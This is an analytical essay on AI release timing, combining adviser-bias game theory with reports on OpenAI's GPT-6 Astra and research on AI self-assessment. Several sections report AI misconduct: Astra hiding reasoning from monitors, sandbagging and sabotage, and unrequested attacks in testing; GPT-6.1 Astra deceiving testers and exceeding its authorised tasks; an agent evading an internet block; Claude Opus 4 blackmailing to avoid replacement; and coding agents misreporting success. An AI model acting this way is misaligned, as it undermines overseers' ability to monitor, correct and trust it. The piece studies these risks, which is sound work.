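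If both advisers lean the same way, the second has no reason to correct the first's exaggeration. For example, if the right date is 1.5 and one early-leaning adviser has said 1.4, another early-leaning adviser will agree, but a late-leaning one would object.

The order of speaking matters a great deal. Suppose the principal instead asks two early-leaning advisers separately for the right date and believes the later answer. If the right date is 1.5 and both say so, she releases at 1.5. An adviser that says 1.4 gains nothing, because she will believe the other one, and neither wants to name a date later than the true one. So both can be honest without her committing to anything. With two late-leaning advisers, she would believe the earlier answer.

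This fails if the advisers can agree on an answer beforehand, which seems quite likely for two teams in the same company. It also assumes that both know the exact right date. If each is honestly wrong by a few weeks, the principal can't treat disagreement as a sign of lying. The later of two honest answers will be too late on average, so she has to move it earlier, and an adviser can then gain by exaggerating again.

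Grenadier and colleagues model only one adviser, and some of the reasoning about rebuttals fails when the principal asks for advice as time passes. Suppose an early-leaning adviser says "release" at 1.3, and the principal then asks a late-leaning adviser that prefers to release an eighth after the right date. The second adviser will say "wait" if the right date is anywhere after 1.175, so its objection hardly shows that 1.3 is too early. It will say "release" only after the right date has passed.

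She should therefore question opposed advisers before the first possible release date, while every date is still available. Two late-leaning advisers can also be useful, although Krishna and Morgan's result might suggest otherwise. A single late-leaning adviser, asked repeatedly, reveals the right date an eighth of a year late, but two asked separately in advance can reveal it on time.

### Choosing which way the adviser leans

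Often the principal can have only one adviser but has some choice about which one. A chief executive might rely on either the product team, which is biased toward deploying early, or the safety team, which is biased toward deploying late. How much more biased can the safety team be and still be the better choice?

With an early bias of an eighth, a single report leaves her with an expected loss of 0.0365, and asking again doesn't help if neither side randomizes. Repeated reports from a late-leaning adviser leave her with $d^2 - \frac43 d^3$. Setting this equal to 0.0365 gives $d \approx 0.23$. So a safety team that wants release 12 weeks late serves her as well as a product team that wants it six and a half weeks early. The same calculation for other biases gives:

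| Early bias | Late bias that serves her equally well |
|---|---|
| 1 week | 4 weeks |
| 2 weeks | 6 weeks |
| 1 month | 10 weeks |
| 6.5 weeks | 12 weeks |
| 10.4 weeks | 17 weeks |
| 3 months | 6 months |

If a premature release hurts her four times as much as an equally late one, the late-leaning adviser's advantage grows. Her expected loss from following that adviser becomes $d^2 - d^3$, and a late bias of 24 weeks is then as good for her as an early bias of six and a half weeks.

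The safety team keeps this advantage only if she can keep asking it until release. If she has to announce a date a year ahead, she gets only one report, whichever team she asks, and the team with the larger bias causes the larger loss. With the safety team's late bias of 0.23, her expected loss would be 0.073, twice what it is with the product team. If she can commit to an earliest release date, the direction of the bias no longer matters, and she should pick whichever team has the smaller bias.

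These figures also suggest that when the principal doesn't know the exact size of an early bias, she should set a charge or penalty slightly too high rather than slightly too low. A charge that leaves an early bias of one week gives her an expected loss of 0.0063, while one that creates a late bias of one week gives her a loss of 0.0004 with repeated reports. For an adviser that starts with an early bias of six and a half weeks, the ideal charge delays its preferred date by the same amount, but a charge that delayed it by as much as 18 weeks would still leave her no worse off than having no charge.

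## Developers as advisers

All of these arrangements need a decision-maker who can refuse a release. For most AI models, the only people with that power work for the developer.

### Who can stop a release

Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), an internal Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards, the company's leaders approve or reject its advice, and a board committee oversees the decisions. The leaders also brief that committee on the safety evaluations for major releases, according to OpenAI's *Update on safety and security practices*. They therefore act as both the advisory group's principal and the board's adviser.

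Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to tell a developer to restrict or withdraw a general-purpose model in the EU, and to fine one that refuses. The accord that six technology companies signed at the White House in September 2026 is voluntary, so nobody can use it to stop a release. California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish a risk assessment before they release a frontier model, but it doesn't give anyone the power to block the release.

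The US government has held up releases of AI models. *Beware delaying public deployment*, a blog post from mid-2026, reports that the government put export controls on Anthropic's Claude Fable and kept OpenAI's GPT-5.6 from public deployment. Another 2026 blog post, *GPT-6 Astra goes critical and OpenAI keeps the key*, says that Fable came back in July with the government involved. A developer in the US therefore can't be sure who will decide on its next release, and a frank report about a model's dangers may lead the government to step in when it otherwise wouldn't have.

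### Where an early bias comes from

A developer collects the revenue from a release but usually bears only part of the harm. In *AI Safety and Competition*, Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026) work out how far this moves the developer's decision from what would be best for society.

The model has two periods. A safe system earns the developer 1 per period and gives its customers a further benefit $C$. The system is unsafe with probability $p$. Releasing an unsafe system does damage $D$. The developer pays $L$ of this and then withdraws the system. The developer can spend the first period testing the system instead of releasing it. The test catches an unsafe system with probability $s$ and never fails a safe one.

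Suppose that the two periods count equally and that the test catches more than half of unsafe systems. Compared with testing first, releasing now gains one more period of profit if the system is safe. If it is unsafe, the developer pays for harm that the test would have prevented with probability $s$. It therefore releases now if

$$(1-p) > p\,s\,L, \qquad\text{whereas society would want this only if}\qquad (1-p)(1+C) > p\,s\,D.$$

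The table takes $s = 0.8$, $C = 1$ and $D = 20$.

| | Release now if the risk is below | Release after a clean test if the risk is below |
|---|---|---|
| Best for society | 11% | 33% |
| Developer that pays 4 | 24% | 56% |
| Developer that pays 10 | 11% | 33% |
| Developer that pays all 20 | 6% | 20% |

A developer that pays 4 releases a system untested when the risk of disaster is between 11% and 24%, although society would want it tested first. In general, the developer accepts odds of disaster $\frac{D}{L(1+C)}$ times as high as society would, or 2.5 times as high here. Because the model has only two periods, it measures the gap between developer and society in risk, not in weeks.

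### Racing a rival

Competition can make a developer release early even when it would have to pay for all the harm. Choi and colleagues assume that whichever of two developers releases first keeps more than half of the market later, because users supply data that improves the model, a better model helps its developer build the next one, and customers find it hard to switch. The two developers' risks are also correlated, because most systems are built on similar foundations.

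Suppose tests are perfect, each system has a 20% chance of being unsafe, and a developer that releases an unsafe system loses 5. Releasing alone in the first period then has an expected payoff of $0.8 - 1 = -0.2$, so the two developers' combined payoff is highest if they test and wait. If the correlation between the two systems' safety is one half, both are safe 72% of the time. The developer that went first then keeps a share $k$ of the later market instead of half, for an expected gain of $0.72\,(k - 0.5)$.

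| First mover's later share | Gain from releasing now if the rival waits | Gain from releasing now if the rival releases | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | −0.13 | −0.03 | Both wait |
| 70% | −0.06 | +0.04 | Both wait, or both release |
| 80% | +0.02 | +0.12 | Both release |

When both release, each expects 0.34, compared with 0.44 if both wait. In the middle row, each releases only because it expects the other to. Choi and colleagues call this a race driven by the "fear of missing out". Releasing looks better once the rival releases, because the two split the market and each expects only half of the first-period loss, while each would still lose the same share by waiting.

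In the earlier models, the adviser had a fixed bias that the principal knew. Here, the developer's bias depends on what it expects its rival to do next month, so a regulator who has dealt with the same company for years may still misjudge its bias.

*Optimal Release Timing of AI Systems* (2026), a preprint, assumes that each developer's model improves continuously until release. In equilibrium, developers always release earlier than would be best for society. A minimum quality standard can fully correct this. A tax on the harm corrects part of it but leaves the incentive to release first. A compulsory delay between announcement and release backfires, because developers race to announce and the model's quality is fixed at announcement. An earliest release date like the one in the running example shouldn't have this problem, since announcing sooner doesn't move the date forward.

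### Why a developer might lean late

In the first table, a developer that pays for all the harm is *more* cautious than society would like, because its customers get half of the benefit. At a risk of 8%, it runs a test, although society would prefer immediate release. Choi and colleagues find that the developer and society agree only when $L = D/(1+C)$, which is 10 in the example.

A developer may also wait for its rival to release first. Suppose the risks are perfectly correlated, so that one release reveals whether both systems are safe. The risk is 40%, an unsafe release causes a loss of 2.6, each developer's test catches 70% of flaws independently of the other's, and the first mover keeps 60% of the market. If both release now, they gain 0.16 between them, more than the 0.07 they would gain by testing and waiting. But neither releases, because a developer expects to lose 0.08 if it goes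 first alone and does better by waiting if its rival releases.

Some late bias comes from wanting to keep a strong model in-house. *Beware delaying public deployment* points out that rivals can reduce the leading developer's advantage by using a public model for their own research or training on its outputs. If the leader holds the model back, it can still use it internally. It may then rush to develop its systems but feel much less urgency to release them, and an outsider who sees only the release dates could mistake this for caution.

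Safety staff may want a later deployment date because they fear blame for an accident. But they may also know about flaws that the sales forecasts leave out, and if so, their date could be the right one.

### GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI first reported on Astra on 7 August 2026, when the evaluations were a few days old. It told Axios before anyone else, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). OpenAI wrote in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it "cannot rule out" that Astra had reached the Critical level. A model reaches this level if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without human help, or can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such systems when given only a goal.

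Outsiders could reasonably believe that Astra was not ready, because the announcement had consequences for OpenAI and ran against any wish to release quickly. OpenAI's framework requires safeguards for a Critical model during development as well as at release, and the company paused internal work on Astra that did not yet meet stricter security rules. OpenAI wrote on 18 August that its new research controls had caused "great cost and delays".

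They had less reason to conclude that OpenAI was being unusually candid. A company that says it can't rule out that its model breaks into hardened systems is also telling customers that the model is very good. OpenAI made the announcement less than a month after finding that its own agents were probably behind the attack on Hugging Face, when keeping quiet about another dangerous model would have been risky. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) suggested that the delay might be the first public case of a leading developer slowing a model specifically because of cyber concerns. It also reported that OpenAI still meant to release Astra eventually.

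OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, published on 1 September 2026, made two claims backed by very different evidence. The first was that Astra had reached the Critical level. Astra scored 100% on a public test of turning known flaws into working attacks. Because Astra might have seen the answers in training, OpenAI built a new test from 20 recent flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. In this test, Astra found and used two previously unknown flaws. OpenAI was reporting them to the software's maintainers, so at least two people outside the company would be able to check that part of the claim.

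The second report was that Astra's safeguards "sufficiently minimize the risk of severe harm for release". The evidence came from OpenAI's own tests. In a set of attempts to talk the models into forbidden cyber work, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for the previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI also set up decoy targets, modelled on the Hugging Face incident, to see whether a model would attack its surroundings instead of doing its assigned task. Sol attacked the decoys in 56% of tests and Astra in none. Outsiders could check some of the evidence for caution, but they had to take OpenAI's word for the evidence that cleared the release.

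OpenAI gave no release date for Astra, saying only that it was coming soon, according to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026). It released the model two days later. Seetharaman reported for Reuters on 1 September that company officials called Astra significantly more capable than anything OpenAI then offered the public, so the safety announcement also served as a product announcement. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.1 on the same day as Astra. OpenAI had been preparing its launch for weeks and may well have chosen the same date without a rival, even though the timing looks like a race.

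OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in stages, beginning on 3 September. Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reports that selected organisations got access first, followed by paying ChatGPT users and outside programmers in the following days. A small group of testers got the advanced cyber functions. Staging the release split one decision into several, so OpenAI could judge the model ready for some users before judging it ready for everyone.

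OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published that same day, was the report most clearly against the company's interest. It disclosed that Astra was harder to monitor than Sol. Astra had more control over its chain of thought, the written reasoning that OpenAI's monitors read, and was less likely to put incriminating information there. When OpenAI pushed it to evade the monitors, it could deliberately do badly in evaluations without being detected, and it sometimes got away with sabotage. Two days earlier, the company had listed chain-of-thought monitoring among Astra's safeguards without mentioning any of this.

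OpenAI had promised the full test results for launch day, and it stressed that these findings came mostly from tests in which it told the model to evade monitoring. Still, customers and governments didn't learn about the weakness until the model was being released, so only OpenAI's leadership could have used the information to delay the release.

Later evidence from outside testing was less favourable. The UK's AI Security Institute had tested Astra before release in simulated supply-chain attacks, in which an attacker slips malicious code into software that others rely on. Eastern Eye's *OpenAI scraps GPT-6.1 Astra release after safety tests raise concerns* reports that Astra completed an attack nobody had asked for in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for Sol. In some runs, Astra carried on after the testers told it that anything not listed was out of bounds.

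OpenAI's decoy test and the institute's simulation therefore rank the two models in opposite orders. Both results could be right. OpenAI's decoys imitated an incident whose lessons it had just used in training Astra, and a model may do better on such a test than on one designed by somebody else. The institute ran its test without OpenAI's usual safeguards and cautioned that Astra might have behaved differently because it recognised a simulation. The disagreement gives a principal good reason not to rely on a safety comparison designed by the developer.

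### GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI had planned to release the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra, in October, but said on 28 September that it would not. Rai (2026) reports in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* that the model deceived its testers more than its predecessor had, sometimes misstated what it had done, and went beyond its authorised tasks without asking. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar".

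GPT-6.1 Astra was also less prone to stop before finishing a task, according to Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch after safety tests*. Jain explained that it is hard to make a model push through obstacles while keeping it within its limits, so OpenAI couldn't simply have removed the fault and kept the improvement.

OpenAI's answer was simply to wait, which is more credible than advice to deploy when it comes from an adviser that tends to favor early deployment. It told the press this a day before its annual conference for developers, the people most likely to be disappointed. The model would have been part of ChatGPT and Codex, OpenAI's programming tool.

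Two things made it easier for OpenAI to say that GPT-6.1 Astra was not ready, though. The company had released two other models the week before and told reporters that more would follow soon, according to Israel National News' *OpenAI scraps new AI model release over safety standards*. Customers would also have borne much of the harm from an assistant that lies about its work, and they could have taken their business elsewhere, so OpenAI's interest was closer to the public's than it would be for a model that harms people who aren't its customers. The decision shows that OpenAI will hold back a model that would let down its own users, but it is weaker evidence that the company would hold back one that pleases its users and endangers everyone else.

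The announcement gave no new date, and outsiders couldn't tell whether "not yet" meant weeks or a year. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), its safety report on the successor, is dated 17 November, seven weeks after the announcement. The following day, OpenAI cited GPT-6.1 Astra as an example of holding a model back when it needs more time. A delay can therefore improve a developer's reputation, which offsets some of the losses from the delay, and the developer might take this into account when it chooses which model to delay.

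### Coarse categories

OpenAI's framework has two thresholds for each kind of danger, High and Critical. The company put its most capable models from February to August 2026 in the High category for cyberattacks. Each was stronger than the last, but a regulator could not have told from the label alone which to worry about.

This resembles the broad intervals of cheap talk, and the running example allows about two categories when the bias is between one and three months. The theory also predicts that a developer biased toward early release will be more precise about bad news than about readiness. The announcement of 1 September fits this prediction quite well. It gave an exact account of what Astra could break into, but used little more than the word "sufficiently" to describe how safe it was to release.

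But there are simpler explanations. Flaws are easier to prove than safety, so even an unbiased developer would be more precise about dangers than about protections. "Cannot rule out" may have been an honest summary of a few days of testing, and a test on which the model scores 100% can't show how far its abilities extend beyond that test.

Categories may also be coarse because they inform only a few possible decisions. Even an unbiased adviser needs at most one distinct report for each available action. According to OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, the company cut its levels to two in 2025 so that each would match specific duties. High requires safeguards before release, and Critical also requires them during development.

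Lawyers would favour broad wording too, because a precise claim about safety is easier to hold against a company than a general one. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* covers the company's duties under both California's law and the EU AI Act. A responsible developer would also withhold some details of an attack.

*Real Option AI* (Buhai, 2025) offers an explanation for irregular reporting. In its model, a firm chooses how often to publish results, goes quiet just before a major release, and then publishes a burst of results with the release. If the firm announces the quiet period in advance, outsiders learn nothing from the silence itself. Astra doesn't fit this model well, since OpenAI published three statements about it in the four weeks before launch.

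A regulator therefore can't judge how biased a developer is from the number of categories. Some of OpenAI's more specific statements are more useful, because a regulator can check them against later events. In August it wrote that it expected its teams to pause an activity if they could not dismiss a serious monitoring alert within 30 minutes. On 20 September an agent in training got round a block on internet access. The monitors raised an alert after 15 minutes, but OpenAI stopped the run only about two and a half hours later, according to Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*. If the alert was serious, the monitoring worked better than the staff's response to it.

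### The dispute over the right date

Calling a developer's bias "early" presupposes that somebody knows the right date, and there are serious arguments that releases already come too late.

Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, makes the broadest of these. He compares superintelligence to risky surgery for a condition that is otherwise fatal, since about 170,000 people die every day. Suppose that people have 40 years left on average, and that a successful launch would let medicine extend this to 1,400. Launching at once is then better for them than never launching if

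$$(1-x)\times 1400 > 40,$$

where $x$ is the chance that the launch kills everyone. This holds for any $x$ below 97%.

Developers could also delay the launch instead of forgoing it, so Bostrom asks how long it is worth waiting for safety work to reduce the risk. Under his assumptions about life expectancy, about 2.5% of people die each year before the launch. If the risk starts at 20%, waiting another year helps people only if it cuts the risk by at least about two percentage points. If the risk falls by 5% of its current level each year, it is best to launch at once. If it halves every year, the best wait is about 2.6 years, and if it falls by 90% a year, about 1.3 years. Bostrom finds across a wide range of cases that waiting isn't worthwhile when safety work reduces the risk slowly, and that the best wait is short when it reduces the risk quickly.

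These results count only people alive now. Bostrom leaves future generations for later work, but he cites his earlier paper, which showed that very long delays can be best if future generations count and the delay makes extinction less likely. Discounting future years also lengthens the wait in most cases. He is also writing about a technology that might end ageing. Holding back a model like Astra for a month deprives its users of a month of better software and leaves some security flaws unrepaired for longer, which is a real loss but much smaller than the one in his calculation.

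*Beware delaying public deployment* deals more closely with ordinary release decisions. Its author worries most about AI that developers use internally to build its successor. If that system has the wrong aims, or serves only a few people, it can pass this on to later systems long before the public sees any of them. Delaying public release does nothing about this, leaves outsiders less aware of what AI can do, and keeps strong models away from independent safety researchers. When the paper was written, Anthropic had been using its model Mythos internally for four months without releasing it to the public, and the author tentatively thinks it should have released Mythos soon after training.

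The author concedes that delaying public release probably reduces misuse in the short run, and that public release speeds up rivals' research. The author therefore recommends only that developers not delay public release unless they also slow down development and internal use. OpenAI's argument for pacing in August meets this condition in part. OpenAI held that the risks of developing and testing models internally grow with the models' abilities, so it slowed training as well as release.

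In many cases, Bostrom favors reaching the capability quickly and then pausing briefly before full deployment, which he calls "swift to harbor, slow to berth". This is compatible with the blog post if the developer spends the pause testing the system, but using the system to build the next one during that time would create the gap that the post warns about.

A developer's private knowledge can't settle this kind of disagreement. Suppose everyone agrees that a system has a 27% chance of being unsafe. Its developer, the one in the first table that loses 4 from an unsafe release, tests first. A regulator who puts the damage from an unsafe release at 20 agrees with this choice, but a critic who puts it at 6 would release immediately and calls the developer timid. If the risk is 15%, the developer releases without testing, which the critic approves of but the regulator calls rushed.

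## AI systems as judges of their own readiness

When an AI agent finishes a programming task, the person who assigned it often reads little besides the agent's own report. A developer that asked a model whether it was fit for release would also be relying on the model's account of itself, with more at stake. The model's answer could be wrong because it misjudges the quality of its own work, because training has led it to say what pleases people, or because it chooses the answer that leads to the release date it prefers. Only the last case matches the adviser in the economic models.

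The principal needs a different remedy in each case. Suppose a model reports that it is ready an eighth of a year too early on average. If it is overconfident, she can wait an extra eighth of a year, and her correction won't change the model's error. If it is strategic, it will offset her correction by reporting even earlier, and she will again learn only the broad intervals that cheap talk can convey. If it is sycophantic, it may report "ready" to an eager product manager and "not yet" to a worried regulator.

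When a person wrongly assesses their own readiness, it is hard to tell whether they want to please, are influenced by the consequences of their answer, or don't know better. With an AI system, the principal can ask the same question many times from the same starting point, changing one thing each time. If she changes only her own stated opinion and the answer shifts to match it, the system is trying to please her. If she changes only what will happen after each answer and the answer changes, the system is responding to the consequences. If the answer stays wrong whatever she changes, the system probably doesn't know better. A system that recognises the experiment could keep its answers steady on purpose, so steady answers are weaker evidence than changing ones.

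### Which way a system might lean

A system could favour early release because its training rewarded finished tasks and left it in the habit of reporting that work is done. A system with aims of its own might also favour early release, since it can usually pursue them only once someone deploys it. If the developer restricts models that show dangerous skills, such a system has a reason to overstate its safety and to do badly on purpose in tests of those skills.

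The same system might prefer delay when it assesses its replacement. *AI Testing Should Account for Sophisticated Strategic Behaviour* (Kovařík, Petersen and colleagues, 2025) cites Anthropic's finding that Claude Opus 4 resorted to blackmail 84% of the time when it believed that another model was about to replace it. This is far from proof that a model would slant a technical report, but it suggests that a developer shouldn't let a model judge its own replacement unchecked. Training that heavily penalises unsafe answers could also bias a model towards delay.

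Or the system may have no preference about its release date. A model's training doesn't usually depend on when the developer releases it, and a model that forgets each conversation may have nothing to gain from a particular answer. Its assessment could still be poor, but the principal could treat its errors as ordinary measurement error.

### Models with a stated bias

Hasani Balyani and colleagues had language models play the adviser in a single-report game like the running example. In their version, a number between 0 and 1 replaces the right date, and a receiver replaces the principal. The instructions gave each model a bias towards higher numbers. The eight models sent 39,569 messages in total.

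The table shows how much the messages revealed, from 0 for nothing to 1 for everything. The averages exclude one model that often failed to follow the required format. The second column gives the bias in weeks, treating the range as one year.

| Bias | In weeks | Most reports possible in theory | Information in the best equilibrium | Information in the models' messages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.5 | 7 | 0.53 | 0.96 |
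| 0.04 | 2 | 4 | 0.33 | 0.91 |
| 0.08 | 4 | 3 | 0.22 | 0.85 |
| 0.12 | 6 | 2 | 0.18 | 0.82 |

The messages became less informative as the bias rose, as the theory predicts, but they stayed far more informative than any equilibrium allows. The models reported the true number plus their bias rather than a vague range, and at the smallest bias 99.5% of reports were within 0.002 of that sum. In the running example, such an adviser with a right date of 1.4 and a late bias of 0.12 would say "1.52" every time, and the principal could subtract the bias to recover the right date. By the paper's figures, the receiver's typical loss at that bias was about 0.002, compared with 0.035 in the two-report equilibrium.

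Telling the models to maximise their own payoff, instead of stressing honesty, made almost no difference. But when the instructions gave the right number of intervals, the four reasoning models named one of the theory's intervals in 20% to 99% of messages, while the other four models almost never did. The reasoning models may have been recalling a textbook formula. When the instructions asked for two intervals too many, only Gemini 3.5 Flash regularly gave the true partition instead, in 9% to 35% of its messages.

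These results are encouraging but don't show that the models would stay honest when honesty is against their interests. The receiver was a statistical program fitted to each model's messages, so it learned to remove the exaggeration. Against such a receiver, a model with a bias of 0.12 does better by being transparent, which loses it about 0.014, than by sending the equilibrium's vague reports, which would lose it about 0.050. The receiver also had hundreds of messages paired with the true numbers, whereas a principal sees few major releases and may never learn what the right date was.

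### Predicting their own success

A model's good faith is of limited use if the model can't judge whether its work succeeded. In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026) had three models attempt 100 difficult programming tasks. They then showed each finished piece of code to a second agent built on the same model and asked for the probability that the code was right.

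| Model | Average predicted success | Actual success |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 Codex | 73% | 35% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 77% | 22% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 61% | 27% |

A principal with a record of past outcomes can correct the average error in a model's probability estimates. For GPT-5.2 Codex, a standard rescaling removed nearly all of the gap between stated and actual probabilities. But rescaling can't improve a model's ability to tell good work from bad. Given one success and one failure, the three models rated the success higher only 51% to 58% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. After the correction, the principal would get an estimate of about one in three for almost every task.

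The models were slightly better at telling successes from failures before anyone had attempted the task, when they had strictly less information, although the differences were too small to be sure of. Kaddour and colleagues suggest that plausible-looking code reassures the reviewer. In one case, the model put the chance of success at 45% beforehand and correctly named the main risk, then raised its estimate to 82% after seeing code that turned out to be wrong. Asking the reviewer to look for bugs before giving an estimate reduced overconfidence by up to 15 percentage points.

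Those models date from late 2025, and their successors are much more capable but still have the same problem. *FeatureArc* (2026), a benchmark in which agents build software in stages, found that agents left earlier errors unnoticed in 94.9% of the stages that followed a failure. Among runs that reached the same stage of the same task but differed in whether the agent's own final tests passed, the average pass rate on hidden tests was 52.9% when the agent's tests passed and 47.9% when they failed. *Multi-step SWE* (Zeng, Liu and Lin, 2026) tested nine frontier models on 69 chains of 5 to 15 dependent tasks. The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, completed 18.5% of its attempts. Failing agents often stopped early and reported success after checking their work only against their own expectations.

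Giving the model a stake in the outcome doesn't necessarily help. Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, offered models a series of nine contracts, each paying a dollar for success and costing a dollar for failure. They chose the tasks so that a model had a 50% chance of succeeding at each one. The models' choices were roughly rational given the probabilities of success they stated, but those probabilities were too high, so the models accepted too many contracts.

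Some models learned from their losses. By the fifth contract, Claude Sonnet 3.5 was accepting about half, the ideal share, and its profits rose. GPT-4.1 hardly changed and made about zero profit. Sonnet's stated confidence fell much less than its acceptance rate, so a principal would have learned more about its caution from its decisions than from its confidence estimates. But Sonnet had mostly learned to decline more often and was hardly better at choosing which contracts to decline.

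### Reporting their own failures

Coding agents also write reports on work they have already done, and people rely on these reports every day. In *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, Yang, He and colleagues (2026) checked 435 reports from real conversations against records of what the agents had done. They found at least one false or unsupported claim in 162 of the reports (37%). In a separate set of 339 claims that agents admitted were false or unsupported after users challenged them, 69% overstated success.

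In one conversation, an agent told the user that it had repaired a database so that the necessary tables would exist. The user restarted the server and got the same errors. The agent looked again only after that, and found that its new routine discarded every instruction it was supposed to run. This looks more like carelessness than deceit, but the agent still gave the user a false assurance.

Training can make false assurances more common if the scorer rewards claims of success. Yang and colleagues describe a model that learned to predict the output of software tools and began adding assurances of success to its predictions. These assurances raised its marks from an AI judge but did not make the predictions more accurate. A developer that trains a model on human approval and then asks it whether it is ready may get the same kind of assurance, even if the model has no preference about when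 it is released.

Two smaller studies try to distinguish concealment from a tendency to please. *Truthgate* (2026) gave a small model, Qwen3.5-4B, programming tasks that had no honest solution because one test contradicted the others. The model never hid a failure in 36 runs. In nine of the first twelve, it edited the contradictory test and said the task was done, but it admitted the edit every time. With so few runs, the true rate of concealment could be as high as about 8%, and results from a model this small may not apply to the largest ones.

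*Low-Cost Assays for Measuring Model Behavior Across Vendors and Releases* (2026) compared fourteen coding agents. Few of them took a shortcut and reported the job as done. They differed much more when a user insisted on something that the project's documentation contradicted. Over six such replies, Codex and Gemini 3.5 Flash always went along with the user without pointing out the contradiction, while Claude Code, Opus 5, Fable 5 and Kimi K3 never did. A principal who wants a useful assessment should therefore ask for it before she reveals what she hopes to hear.

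A developer can also train a system to admit mistakes, which she can't do with a consultant. *Spilling the Beans* (2025) describes one way. Its training set has 385 factual questions, each with one conversation where the model answers correctly and one where it answers falsely. In both, a user then asks whether the answer was true, and the model replies honestly. The aim is for this habit to carry over to admitting hidden objectives. It may not, because the training examples cover errors that the developer already knows about and that the model loses nothing by admitting.

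### Asking many copies

If a developer asks a thousand copies of a model whether a system is ready, their agreement is much weaker evidence than agreement among a thousand people. Suppose that a fifth of flawed systems have a flaw that this model can't detect. Every copy will call those systems ready, so a unanimous verdict can multiply the odds of readiness by at most five, however many copies there are. A unanimous verdict from ten advisers who each *independently* missed the flaws in a fifth of flawed systems could multiply the odds by almost ten million.

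Models from different companies also make some of the same mistakes. When Kaddour and colleagues asked three models to predict their success, all three agreed on 87% of tasks, but only 13% of those agreements were right. Telling the models to look for problems cut agreement to 44% of tasks and raised the share of correct agreements to 38%. A principal who gets a unanimous answer from several models should probably ask them again and tell them to look for problems.

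A principal who has two advisers who lean toward early release can question them separately and believe the later answer, but this method also fails when the advisers are copies of one model. Copies given the same question are likely to give the same answer. If the right date is 1.5 and both copies say 1.375, the principal will release on exactly the date they prefer. People would have to meet to arrange this, but copies can do it without communicating. The principal would do better with models that were trained differently, or with copies that have different information.

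### Models as raters and auditors

Developers already use their models' judgements in ways that could affect releases. In September 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, up from less than 1% in February, and noted that its own models had made the ratings. How much research a model can do is relevant to the thresholds in Anthropic's safety policy, so the models are helping to measure something that could restrict them or their successors. If they overstated Claude's share by the same factor every month, the 26% figure is too high but the proportional increase is accurate. If newer models rated the later months more generously, part of the increase could come from the change in raters.

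Models don't always favour their own work. Kaddour and colleagues found that GPT-5.2 Codex rated its own code 23 percentage points higher than other models' code, but Gemini 3 Pro rated GPT-5.2 Codex's code 19 points higher than its own. Using another company's model as the rater therefore doesn't guarantee stricter ratings.

Models seem more dependable when they check a report against a record. Yang and colleagues used GPT-6 Astra to build a detector that breaks an agent's report into claims and looks for evidence in the log of the agent's actions. Compared with human annotations of 419 reports, the detector scored 93% on a measure that penalises both missed falsehoods and false alarms. The same model scored about 80% when it was given the same logs and simply asked whether it could find any unfaithful claims.

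An auditor of this kind could catch a developer's model claiming to have run a test it never ran, but couldn't confirm that the system is safe to release, because logs don't record whether a system is safe.

### Tests that look like real work

The principal can also make tests look like real tasks, and either erase the AI system's memory after each test or run many identical copies of it. *Imperfect Recall and AI Delegation* (Chen, Ghersengorin and Petersen, 2024) works out what she gains from this.

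In the model, a system is either aligned, with the same preferences as the principal, or misaligned, and the principal can't see which. A deployed system chooses between a good action and a bad one. The principal gains $G$ from the good action and loses 1 from the bad one. A misaligned system gains $R$ from the bad action and loses 1 from the good one. Without deployment, everyone gets zero. If a misaligned system could distinguish tests from deployment, it would behave well until deployment and badly afterwards, so testing would be pointless.

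Suppose instead that she runs $N$ tests that the system can't tell from each other or from the real task, and deploys it only if it chooses the good action in all of them. With no memory and no clues, a misaligned system has to choose the good action with the same probability $p$ every time. Its expected payoff is

$$p^N\left[(1-p)R - p\right].$$

If it always chooses the bad action, it never gets deployed. If it always chooses the good one, it gets deployed but loses 1. It does best in between, at

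$$p = \frac{N}{N+1}\cdot\frac{R}{R+1}.$$

For a dangerous capability, take $G = 0.1$, so the bad action does ten times as much harm as the good action does good. Let $R = 9$, and suppose half of all such systems are misaligned.

| Tests | Chance that a misaligned system behaves well each time | Chance that it passes every test | Its expected gain | Principal's expected payoff if she deploys after a pass |
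|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 45% | 45% | 2.03 | −0.064 |
| 5 | 75% | 24% | 0.36 | 0.029 |
| 10 | 82% | 13% | 0.11 | 0.043 |
| 30 | 87% | 1.6% | 0.005 | 0.050 |

If the deployer deployed without testing, she would expect to lose 0.45. One test isn't enough to make deployment worthwhile, but five are, and with thirty she gets almost as much as if she knew which systems were aligned. Chen and colleagues call this the *screening* effect. More tests make a misaligned system behave better in each one, but it has to pass them all, so its chance of passing still falls.

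Testing also has a *disciplining* effect. A misaligned system that is deployed still chooses the good action most of the time, because it doesn't know that the tests are over. The principal can benefit from this if $R$ is greater than $1/G$. Suppose $G = 1$, $R = 3$, and half of systems are misaligned, as before. The principal runs many tests and promises to deploy any system that behaves well in at least a set share of them, just under 75%. A misaligned system then behaves well just often enough to pass, and deploying it gives her a payoff of about 0.5. Her total payoff approaches 0.75, compared with 0.5 if she deployed only aligned systems.

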